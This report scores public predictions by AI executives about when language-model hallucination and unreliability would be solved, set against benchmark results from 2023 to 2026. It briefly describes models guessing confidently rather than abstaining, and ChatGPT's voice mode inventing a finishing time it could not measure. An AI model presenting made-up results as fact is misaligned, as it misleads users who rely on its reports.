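# When AI Developers Said Reliability Would Be Solved: The Predictions and What Happened

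## What makes a prediction scoreable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. They also sometimes fail at tasks they usually do well. Since 2023, the people who run the companies that build these models have publicly predicted when these faults would go away, and several of their dates have passed. Checking these predictions takes some preparation because "reliable" has more than one meaning, and a forecaster may have been wrong on one and right on another.

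One of the more cautious early statements came from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on 27 March 2023 as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*. Patel asked how many years would pass between AI becoming very valuable and AI matching people across the board. Sutskever hesitated to give a number, saying that optimists who work on a technology "tend to underestimate the time it takes to get there". He used self-driving cars to calibrate his own guess. A Tesla driving itself can look as if it can do everything, he said, but there was "still a long way to go in terms of reliability", and language models might be in a similar position.

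Patel then asked Sutskever what would have gone wrong if, by 2030, language models had produced little economic value. Sutskever answered that the problem would be reliability. If "you still have to look over the answers and double-check everything", he said, the systems are worth less. He said both before and after this explanation that he thought the outcome was unlikely.

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, recorded a talk with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls reliability "currently the single biggest obstacle" to making the models truly useful. He hoped for models that ask for clarification when a request is unclear and admit when they do not know something. "I think we'll see a lot of that in the next two years," he said.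 The prediction has a deadline, March 2025, but it is much less clear what anyone should have looked for then.

### How a fluent answer can be false

A language model learns by guessing the next word in a great many texts, and its guesses improve with training. To produce an answer, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and picks another. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, a sliding-tile game in which a player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order. He writes each scrambled board and the moves that solve it as one "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols, then trains a model to imitate these sentences, so that when it predicts the next symbol it is in effect choosing the next move.

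No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. Developers can add retrieval, which fetches documents or web pages for the model to answer from, but the basic process relies only on patterns learned in training. Those patterns are usually enough for spelling, grammar, and facts repeated in thousands of texts. But a private person's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has seen little or nothing about the person can still produce a date in the correct format, even though 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

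*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using Adam Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, was asked for the date three times and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Three popular chatbots were also asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles, each with a year, and every title and year was wrong. One of the titles, "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", is plausible for a computer scientist, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

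A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI model presents as fact. In Kalai's case, the model could have abstained with a reply such as "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training and testing reward a guess over that reply.

Sutskever knew about the problem and explained his optimism in the talk with Huang. He described two stages of training. In the first, the model learns about the world by predicting the next word. In the second, people and other AI systems teach it how to behave, including to be truthful. He expected steady research on the second stage to make models more reliable. This was a reasonable argument that reliability would improve, but it gave no basis for predicting two years rather than five.

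### Capability and reliability

Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct results across repeated runs, varied inputs and long tasks, whereas hallucination is a property of a single statement. A program that deletes the wrong file is unreliable, even though it may not have stated anything false. A chatbot that declined half of all questions at random and answered the rest correctly would never hallucinate, but few people would want to depend on it.

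Capability is the best a system can do, and most published test scores are closer to capability than to reliability. Suppose two agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) each succeed on 60% of attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40. The second has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Their average scores are the same, but the first agent's user can learn which 40 tasks to give to a person, while the second agent's user has to check everything.

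*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that separates the two. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the agent's consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent above gets an overall score of 1 and the second gets 0.04. An agent that failed every run would also get 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

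Consistency is one of four parts of reliability in their scheme, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The others are robustness (whether performance holds up when someone rewords the request or a tool breaks), predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). Predictability includes calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

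The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model did each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions and with deliberate tool failures. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three parts, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer rules, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It seems fairly certain that reliability improved less than accuracy, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because 26 tasks is a small sample and the researchers tried only one set of supporting software for each test.

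Models can also be inconsistent on tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested models on 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and they succeeded at least once in every group. When a model had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Models from about the same period had contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow.

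Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already failed it, so those percentages don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter such an error. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images. The test does show that the best models sometimes failed tasks they could do.

Sutskever had come to find this puzzling himself. By November 2025 he had left OpenAI and was running his own company. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel that month, he described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first. He could not easily reconcile this with the models' results on hard tests, and he thought their economic impact was "dramatically behind" those results. One of his guesses was that developers, wanting good scores at launch, choose training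 exercises that resemble the tests.

### Event, measure, threshold, deadline

Nobody could ever mark the invented prediction "AI assistants will soon stop making things up" wrong, even though most readers would feel they understood it. "Soon" sets no deadline, and "stop" could mean no errors at all or just few enough that people no longer complain.

A scoreable version might read: "By 31 December 2028, an AI assistant on general sale will answer at least 900 of the 1,000 questions in a named public test of facts, without using search, and get fewer than 10 wrong." This version includes the four things a prediction needs: a deadline, a type of system, a test and a passing score.

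- The event is an assistant that anyone can buy passing the test. A research model that never leaves the laboratory would not count.
- The measure is the error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. "Without search" makes it a closed-book test, one of what the model can answer from training alone.
- The threshold is an error rate below 1%, with at least 900 answers. The second condition matters because a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out.
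- The deadline is the last day of 2028.

The measure causes the most trouble in practice. Besides the error rate, developers and testers often quote a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers plus abstentions. Suppose last year's model got 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstained on 10. This year's gets 80 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 2. The error rate has fallen from 30% to 18%, but the hallucination rate has risen from 75% to 90% because the new model nearly always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Someone who had predicted "fewer hallucinations" could correctly cite the first rate as evidence of success, and a critic could correctly cite the second as evidence of failure. The choice of test also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty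 and the judge.

Few executives include all four parts when they make a prediction, and it would be unfair to discard every prediction that lacks one. If the speaker gave no measure, this report uses the one closest to their words. If the speaker described the present ("our models already make fewer errors than people do"), the deadline is the day of the statement. Each prediction then gets one of six verdicts.

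| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met | The event happened by the deadline and reached the threshold. |
| Met late | The event happened, but after the deadline. |
| Partly met | Some parts came true and others did not, or the prediction holds on one fair measure and fails on another. |
| Missed | The deadline has passed and the event has not happened. |
| Still open | The deadline lies in the future. |
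| Too vague to score | No fair reading settles what would have made the prediction false. |

Sutskever's two-year forecast to Huang is too vague to score. It has a deadline and a rough event, but "a lot of that" is not a threshold, and he named no measure. Calibration would be a sensible measure, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved, but a supporter could count any improvement as "a lot", while a critic could insist on models that people no longer need to check. The scenario he discussed with Patel is also too vague to score. Patel supplied a date, 2030, but there is no figure for how little economic value would count as a disappointment.

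A verdict on a prediction is only weak evidence about the judgement of the person who made it. Someone who gives events a 70% chance should expect to be wrong three times in ten, so a single miss proves little. Most of the predictions below came without a probability, only phrases such as "I think" and "I'm pretty confident", which listeners tend to drop when they repeat a forecast.

### Choosing the cases

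Each main case is a public, dated statement by a named person who builds or sells AI systems. The statement either sets a deadline, explicitly or implicitly, or describes a state of affairs that someone could check. The same test applies to sceptics' predictions and to older forecasts about other technologies.

These conditions favour bold statements. An interviewer can make a headline from "within two years" but not from "I hesitate to give you a number". Reporters repeat the bold forecast and critics save it, so it is easy to find a few years later. A cautious forecast gets less notice when it is made, and nobody has a motive to look for it if it comes true. Summaries also lose details needed to score a prediction. *AI Opener*, NVIDIA's write-up of the talk with Huang, includes Sutskever's line that "the frontier is in reliability" but leaves out his two-year timeframe. Turing Post's *Large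 language models are making things up* reduces his view to a belief that hallucinations will fade with time, and contrasts it with the opposing view of Yann LeCun of Meta.

So the share of misses among these cases cannot serve as an estimate of how often AI developers are wrong in general. It is probably too high, by an unknown amount. The cases can show whether particular well-known statements held up, and where the outcome differed from what the speaker expected.

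The same criteria apply to predictions that reliability would not be solved. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…* (O'Brien, 2023) reported doubts from that summer under a headline that ended with the quotation "This isn't fixable". That claim is as bold as anything the developers said, but it is harder to score because a prediction of "never" has no deadline at which it could be confirmed. A fix could prove it wrong, but only if both sides had agreed beforehand how few errors would count as fixed.

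## Sam Altman, 2023: a much better place within two years

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was touring the world to talk about ChatGPT, which was then six months old. He met students at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi on Thursday 8 June, according to The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi*. Ganesh Bagler, a professor there, asked him about hallucinations. Bagler had spent years using AI systems, including a precursor of ChatGPT, to invent South Asian recipes such as new kinds of biryani, and a single made-up ingredient could spoil a dish. He told Altman that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe.

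O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, gives the fullest version of the reply. Altman said he thought OpenAI would get hallucination to "a much, much better place" and that this would take about "a year and a half, two years". He added, "But at that point we won't still talk about these." He also said that creativity has to be balanced against perfect accuracy, and that the model would need to learn which one the user wants.

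This last remark is all the reasoning he gave, and he didn't explain why the work should take two years. The remark does describe a real difficulty, since a new biryani needs inventive spicing and accuracy about what people can eat. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, a company that sells AI-written marketing text, even told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave clients ideas for stories. Altman was frank about ChatGPT's reliability in 2023, telling the same audience that he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

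### How the answer became a promise

A firmer version was circulating by the next day. Basheer (2023), in *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman*, quoted him as saying, "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." This version omits the "I think" in the Associated Press wording, replaces "a much, much better place" with "fix", and makes the earliest date six months sooner.

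Another report of the visit, *AI hallucination problem is real, working to improve it* (Paul, 2023), quotes Altman as saying "we're working to improve it" but gives no date. It also quotes him as saying, of creativity and accuracy, that OpenAI was "trying to minimise the latter", which taken literally would mean making ChatGPT less accurate. Either Altman misspoke or he was misquoted. Analytics Drift reported that OpenAI needed roughly a year "to perfect the model", apparently from a different interview on the same trip, so Altman may have given more than one estimate that week.

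It is fairest to score the version O'Brien printed, which is the longest and keeps the hedges. O'Brien described it as "optimism, if not an outright commitment", which seems right. Altman promised less than a fix for hallucination. A promise to fix it would clearly have failed, because OpenAI's models still hallucinate. Emily Bender, a linguist O'Brien interviewed, thought no fix was possible.

A year and a half from 8 June 2023 is 8 December 2024, and two years is 8 June 2025. Altman predicted that hallucination would be much less of a problem by then and that people would have stopped talking about it. Either prediction could come true without the other.

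### SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI releases each major model with a "system card", a report on how the company tested it. The 2024 and 2025 cards include results from SimpleQA and PersonQA, two tests of factual questions that models must answer without looking anything up. These results are the closest thing to a public record of the models' factual accuracy over time.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in October 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with one indisputable answer that does not change over time. According to the summary *SimpleQA*, trainers wrote the questions while browsing the web, and a question was included only if two trainers independently reached the same answer. A third trainer then answered a sample of 1,000 questions and matched the agreed answers 94.4% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, the developers estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty,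 so even a perfect model would score only around 97%. The questions are deliberately hard, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, answered under 40% of them correctly.

PersonQA asks about people, using publicly available facts. OpenAI keeps the test in-house, so nobody outside can rerun it.

In the cards, OpenAI reports "accuracy" and "hallucination rate" for each model. Its "hallucination rate" on these tests is the error rate, the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. The model abstains on the remaining questions. The table gives OpenAI's two figures, the abstention rate, and the hallucination rate as defined earlier.

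| Test and date of card | Model | Right | Wrong (error rate) | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, April 2025 | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, April 2025 | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |
| SimpleQA, August 2025 | GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
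| | o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| | GPT-5 (fast) | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| | GPT-5 (thinking) | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| | GPT-5 (thinking, mini) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The April and August rows are not fully comparable, even for the same model. OpenAI scored o3 at 49% on SimpleQA in April and 54% in August, and explains in the August card that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. A five-point gap between cards may therefore mean only that OpenAI updated a model or reran the test, so comparisons within one card are safer.

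The series also starts with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, eleven months after Altman spoke. The table has no figure for the version of ChatGPT that Bagler was asking about.

### The rise of April 2025

The period in which Altman expected improvement began just as OpenAI released the full version of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Four months later, on 16 April 2025, the company released its successors, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. They were better at mathematics and programming but made more mistakes about people. The error rate on PersonQA rose from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* noted that o4-mini's rate was 48%, three times that of o1.

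In the April card, OpenAI said that small models like o4-mini hallucinate more because they know less about the world. It said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. The company added that it needed more research to understand the result.

The explanation for o3 fits the numbers. Out of every 100 questions, o1 attempted 63 and o3 attempted 92, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o3 is the better model on accuracy alone, but someone who has to act on the answers might well prefer o1. Size is a less convincing explanation for o4-mini. It accounts for the lower accuracy, but a model that knows less than o1 should decline to answer more often, and o4-mini declined less than half as often.

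Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School who also works for the software marketplace G2, had a similar view of o3. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), he said that a reasoning model guesses repeatedly until it reaches an answer it accepts, so it will "take more swings at the plate". Sanders also saw a commercial motive for leaving models this way: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption."

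When the two years ran out, then, OpenAI's newest models had higher error rates than o1 on both tests.

### GPT-5, two months after the deadline

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It has a fast model for most questions, a "thinking" model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI trained it partly to hallucinate less often, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

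On SimpleQA, the thinking model got 40% of the questions wrong, compared with 46% for o3, a difference OpenAI called slight. When it did not know the answer, it still gave one almost nine times in ten. The mini version changed much more. It was right about as often as o4-mini (22% against 24%) but wrong on only 26% of questions instead of 75%, because it declined to answer more than half of them. Kalai and colleagues used the two mini models to show that guessing can raise accuracy by two points while nearly tripling errors.

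Most people who use ChatGPT don't ask it obscure trivia with the search function switched off. OpenAI therefore ran another test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. An AI grader, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them. These are the results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card:

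| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (fast) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

More than one in five answers from o3 contained a major error, compared with about one in twenty from the thinking version of GPT-5. The answers contained almost as many correct claims as before, so the drop in errors did not come just from making fewer claims. The fast model improved less, and its answers also became less detailed. Because a router picks the model, an ordinary user would have seen results between those of the two models.

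People who checked the grader's judgements on whether claims were true agreed with only 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader usually caught more errors than the people did. The 4.8% figure is therefore uncertain, but the comparison between the four models is more reliable because the same grader assessed them all.

In a third set of tests, OpenAI asked for long answers about people, places and ideas, using prompts from two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. It then had o3 list the claims in the answers and check them online. The thinking model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not it could browse while answering, so better search can't explain the improvement.

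The same model, without search, made far fewer errors in long answers but only slightly fewer on SimpleQA. The most likely reason is that the model can leave uncertain claims out of a long answer. Each SimpleQA question is about one specific fact, which the model can't leave out without declining to answer.

Altman set no threshold for "much, much better", but halving the errors seems a reasonable minimum. On SimpleQA, the error rate fell by less than a quarter from GPT-4o to the thinking version of GPT-5, too little to meet that minimum. In ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that the thinking model gave 78% fewer answers with a major error than o3, which is well over half. The fast model gave 44% fewer than GPT-4o, just short of half. Bagler and Altman were talking about the answers people get from ChatGPT, so ordinary use is the closer measure. The first claim therefore counts as met, two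 months late.

The verdict is a close call. "Something like that" could be stretched to cover two months. ChatGPT was also quite possibly already much better in June 2025 than in June 2023, since it had gained web search, but OpenAI's series has no 2023 figure to compare against. However, the evidence for the improvement comes from OpenAI's test of its own product. Outsiders' tests of factual knowledge, discussed with Mustafa Suleyman's prediction, are a useful check on it.

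### The figures after GPT-5

OpenAI has gone on publishing hallucination figures, but with different tests, and it would be a mistake to read them as one falling line.

The first reversal came within months, when GPT-5.1 made major errors more often than GPT-5. Aigazine reported the figures from the card for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GPT-5 made a major error in 7.3% of answers, GPT-5.1 in 8.8%, and the thinking version of GPT-5.2 in 5.8%. Aigazine described the overall improvement over GPT-5.1 as 30 to 40 percent, but the improvement over GPT-5 is about a fifth.

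The 7.3% for GPT-5 is higher than the 4.8% OpenAI gave for the same model in August, yet the share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. A model cannot have become both more and less accurate on one test, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the settings or the way it counts claims. Comparing the August figure for GPT-5 with the December figure for GPT-5.2 would therefore wrongly suggest that major errors had become more common, when the like-for-like comparison shows they became less common.

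The next big change in OpenAI's hallucination testing came with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't include SimpleQA or PersonQA. Instead, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and counted how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both counts, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI later reported the same for two smaller members of the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

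This is a good test of whether OpenAI is fixing known faults, but it doesn't reliably show how often the model is wrong. OpenAI warns against using it that way because errors are especially likely in these conversations. The selection may also favor new models. If some of the flagged mistakes were Sol's own, the test includes conversations chosen because Sol erred in them, so a new model that erred just as often overall, but on other questions, would still score better.

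More attention went to a different result, the "Internal hallucination benchmark" at the end of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, where Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 12.2%. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in Astra's hallucination rate, but the benchmark almost certainly measures something narrower. OpenAI lists it under alignment, not under knowledge or health. OpenAI also writes elsewhere in the announcement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of the two scores (2.9), and in the next sentence calls the test a "capability-hallucination evaluation". On that reading, a model fails when it offers to do something it has no tool for, and factual errors such as wrong dates don't count against it.

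So the 4.8% for GPT-5 and the 4.2% for Astra, which look like neighbouring points on a curve, measure different things.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that the 4.2% figure changed twice. It was 4.2% in the first copies on the afternoon of the launch, 2% by the early evening, and 4.2% again the next day. The figure for Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the run. That is true, but a few points is a lot when the whole figure is 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had given so little detail about the benchmark that readers could not tell how many test items it contained.

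None of this changes the verdict on Altman's claim. OpenAI's comparisons of new models with their immediate predecessors mostly show improvement, though GPT-5.1 is an exception. It is hard to tell from the company's figures how far the error rate in ordinary use has fallen since August 2025.

### "We won't still talk about these"

Altman's other claim is easier to judge. In the last weeks of the two years, hallucinations outside researchers' tests were in the news. Axios listed cases from May 2025. The US health department had issued a report that cited nonexistent studies, and experts found signs that someone had used OpenAI's tools on it. The *Chicago Sun-Times* had printed a summer reading list that attributed invented books to real authors. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of legal decisions involving AI-invented material, had recorded more than 30 for that month.

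On the first episode of OpenAI's podcast, Altman told the host, Andrew Mayne, that people's high degree of trust in ChatGPT was interesting "because, like, AI hallucinates", as quoted by NDTV. He said it should be "the tech that you don't trust that much". Barchart's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Shocked ‘People Have a High Degree of Trust’* (2025) reported the remark on 22 June, two weeks after the two years had ended. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers published the paper by Kalai and colleagues on why models hallucinate, and the company's September 2026 card for Astra still had a section on hallucination.

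Altman may have meant only that hallucination would no longer be the first thing people asked about. That claim is harder to disprove, but the events of May 2025 count against it too. We count the prediction as missed.

The two claims may have been in conflict, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, and the mistakes that remain are then more likely to end up in a court filing or a newspaper. Altman's surprise at how much people trusted ChatGPT fits this explanation. If it is right, a falling error rate would not have reduced discussion of the errors, at least while the number of users was growing so fast.

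### A timer, maybe in another year

Altman made a smaller forecast of the same kind in 2026. A TikTok user had asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his mile run. It could not measure time but gave him a finishing time anyway, and the video spread widely.

Technology journalist Laurie Segall asked Altman about the video on her podcast, Mostly Human, in the episode *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026), he called it "a known issue" and said, "Maybe another year before something like that works well." iHeartMedia's announcement of the interview (2026) gives its release date as 2 April, so "another year" runs to about the start of April 2027.

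Headlines stated the remark more firmly than Altman had, much as they had with the Delhi answer. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer* omits the "maybe" and presents a fault in voice mode as one in ChatGPT as a whole.

In the video, voice mode couldn't time a run, and it made up a result instead of saying so. Only the made-up result is a hallucination, of the kind that OpenAI's capability benchmark seems to count. The reply "I can't measure time" would have avoided the hallucination without any timer. The year Altman mentioned refers to making the feature work, which mainly requires giving the model a clock and getting it to use it.

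This makes the forecast much easier to check than the one from Delhi, even though "works well" is vague. In April 2027, anyone with a phone and a stopwatch can ask voice mode to time a few runs and compare the results. An honest refusal would be an improvement but would not count as working. The forecast is still unresolved.

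## Mustafa Suleyman, 2023: largely eliminated by 2025

In June 2023, the month Altman spoke in Delhi, Mustafa Suleyman made a bolder forecast. Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up that built its own language models, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He called this "a big deal" that mattered far more than "the models getting things a bit wrong today".

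Gordon Crovitz quotes the replies to Suleyman in *AI gets accurate*, his own forecast for 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wrote, "I offered to bet him $25k; no reply thus far," and asked Yudkowsky whether he wanted to double the stake. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive and founder of the search engine Neeva, asked Suleyman for relevant papers because he doubted that a model could be more accurate than the internet text it learned from.

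Marcus then added what he called the fine print. He said that when he offered the bet, Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as "model still goofs 20% of the time(!)". Marcus thought that error rate was hopeless for news, biography or medical information, and said that if the companies could do no better, the law should hold them responsible for their errors.

The 20% figure comes from Marcus, and Crovitz quotes no post in which Suleyman gives it. Marcus proposed the terms, so he was in a position to know. But he was also Suleyman's opponent and was using the figure to make him look evasive, so he could easily have left out any conditions attached to it. If the figure is right, Suleyman must have replied to Marcus at some point, but that does not mean he accepted the bet. Crovitz, writing later, still called it "a proposed bet" and reported no agreement.

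Suleyman's next forecast, in *Agents of action*, was more modest. He wrote that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate", which was likely to prove true.

### Twenty per cent of what?

To settle the bet, Marcus and Suleyman would have needed to agree on what to divide the number of wrong answers by. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20.

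| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20 wrong out of 100 asked | 20% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 20 wrong out of 80 attempted | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | 20 wrong out of 40 not answered correctly | 50% |

Suleyman narrowly wins if the bet is about the error rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. He narrowly loses if it is about attempted answers, one in four of which are false. He loses by a wide margin if it is about the hallucination rate, because the model makes something up half the time when it does not have the right answer. "20% of the time" sounds most like the error rate, since the model could go wrong on every question, but someone who acts on the model's answers cares how many of those answers are false. The error rate and the hallucination rate can also move in opposite directions when a model improves, as with the two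 models compared earlier.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. In OpenAI's tests of August 2025, GPT-4o got 52% of SimpleQA wrong. With web search on, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 20.6% of its answers contained a major error and 12.9% of its individual claims were false. The model therefore misses Suleyman's 20% threshold badly on the first measure, misses it narrowly on the second and meets it comfortably on the third. That threshold is undemanding for everyday chat but turned out to be hard to meet on expert questions without search.

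### An outside test

OpenAI's tests of its own products are not enough to judge a forecast about language models in general. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers, published a more suitable test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models take the test closed-book, with instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

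An automated system running GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" counts as wrong, and a reply that the model would need to check a table counts as an abstention. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grades the answers.

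A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and partial answers and abstentions earn nothing. The final score is

100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions,

so it runs from −100 to 100, and the model in the worked example would get 40. The penalty makes guessing a real decision. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, an answer earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

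Jackson and colleagues point out that, under this scoring, a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The researchers also note that all the questions are in English, and that having GPT-5 write them could favour OpenAI's models.

The difficulty of the questions is a bigger problem for judging Suleyman's prediction. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on leading models to make sure enough were hard. We can therefore learn little from the results about how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. The results also probably make later models look somewhat better than they are, because Jackson and colleagues adjusted the difficulty to the weaknesses of models available in 2025.

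### The leading models at the end of 2025

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13. It answered far more questions correctly than its rivals, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88%.

The table shows all three error measures. Artificial Analysis publishes scores, accuracy and hallucination rates, and the other figures are calculated from these. For example, GPT-5 failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of those, so it was wrong on 49% of all questions. The hallucination rate here counts partial answers alongside abstentions. The figures per attempted answer exclude partial answers, which makes little difference.

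| Model | Right | Wrong (error rate) | Wrong, per attempted answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 43% | 88% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

None of these models got down to 20% on any measure. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, came closest on two of them, but it did so by declining to answer many of the questions. If Suleyman's threshold is read as an error rate, the model came close to meeting it, even though it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

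Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models knew more but did not consistently hallucinate less. If Suleyman expected larger models to hallucinate less, these results are evidence against him, though he doesn't explain the basis for his prediction in any of the posts that Crovitz quotes.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard rose quickly in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 40 at its launch in June, seven points ahead of the previous leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra was at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

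Most of Anthropic's gain came from knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly, and Fable 5.1 answered 67.2%. Over the same period the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 72.6%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 hallucinated more than Fable 5, whose rate was 63.6%, because it attempted more of the questions (93.4%). About 26% of its attempted answers were wrong. The most knowledgeable model of September 2026 therefore still missed Suleyman's threshold on these questions by all three measures.

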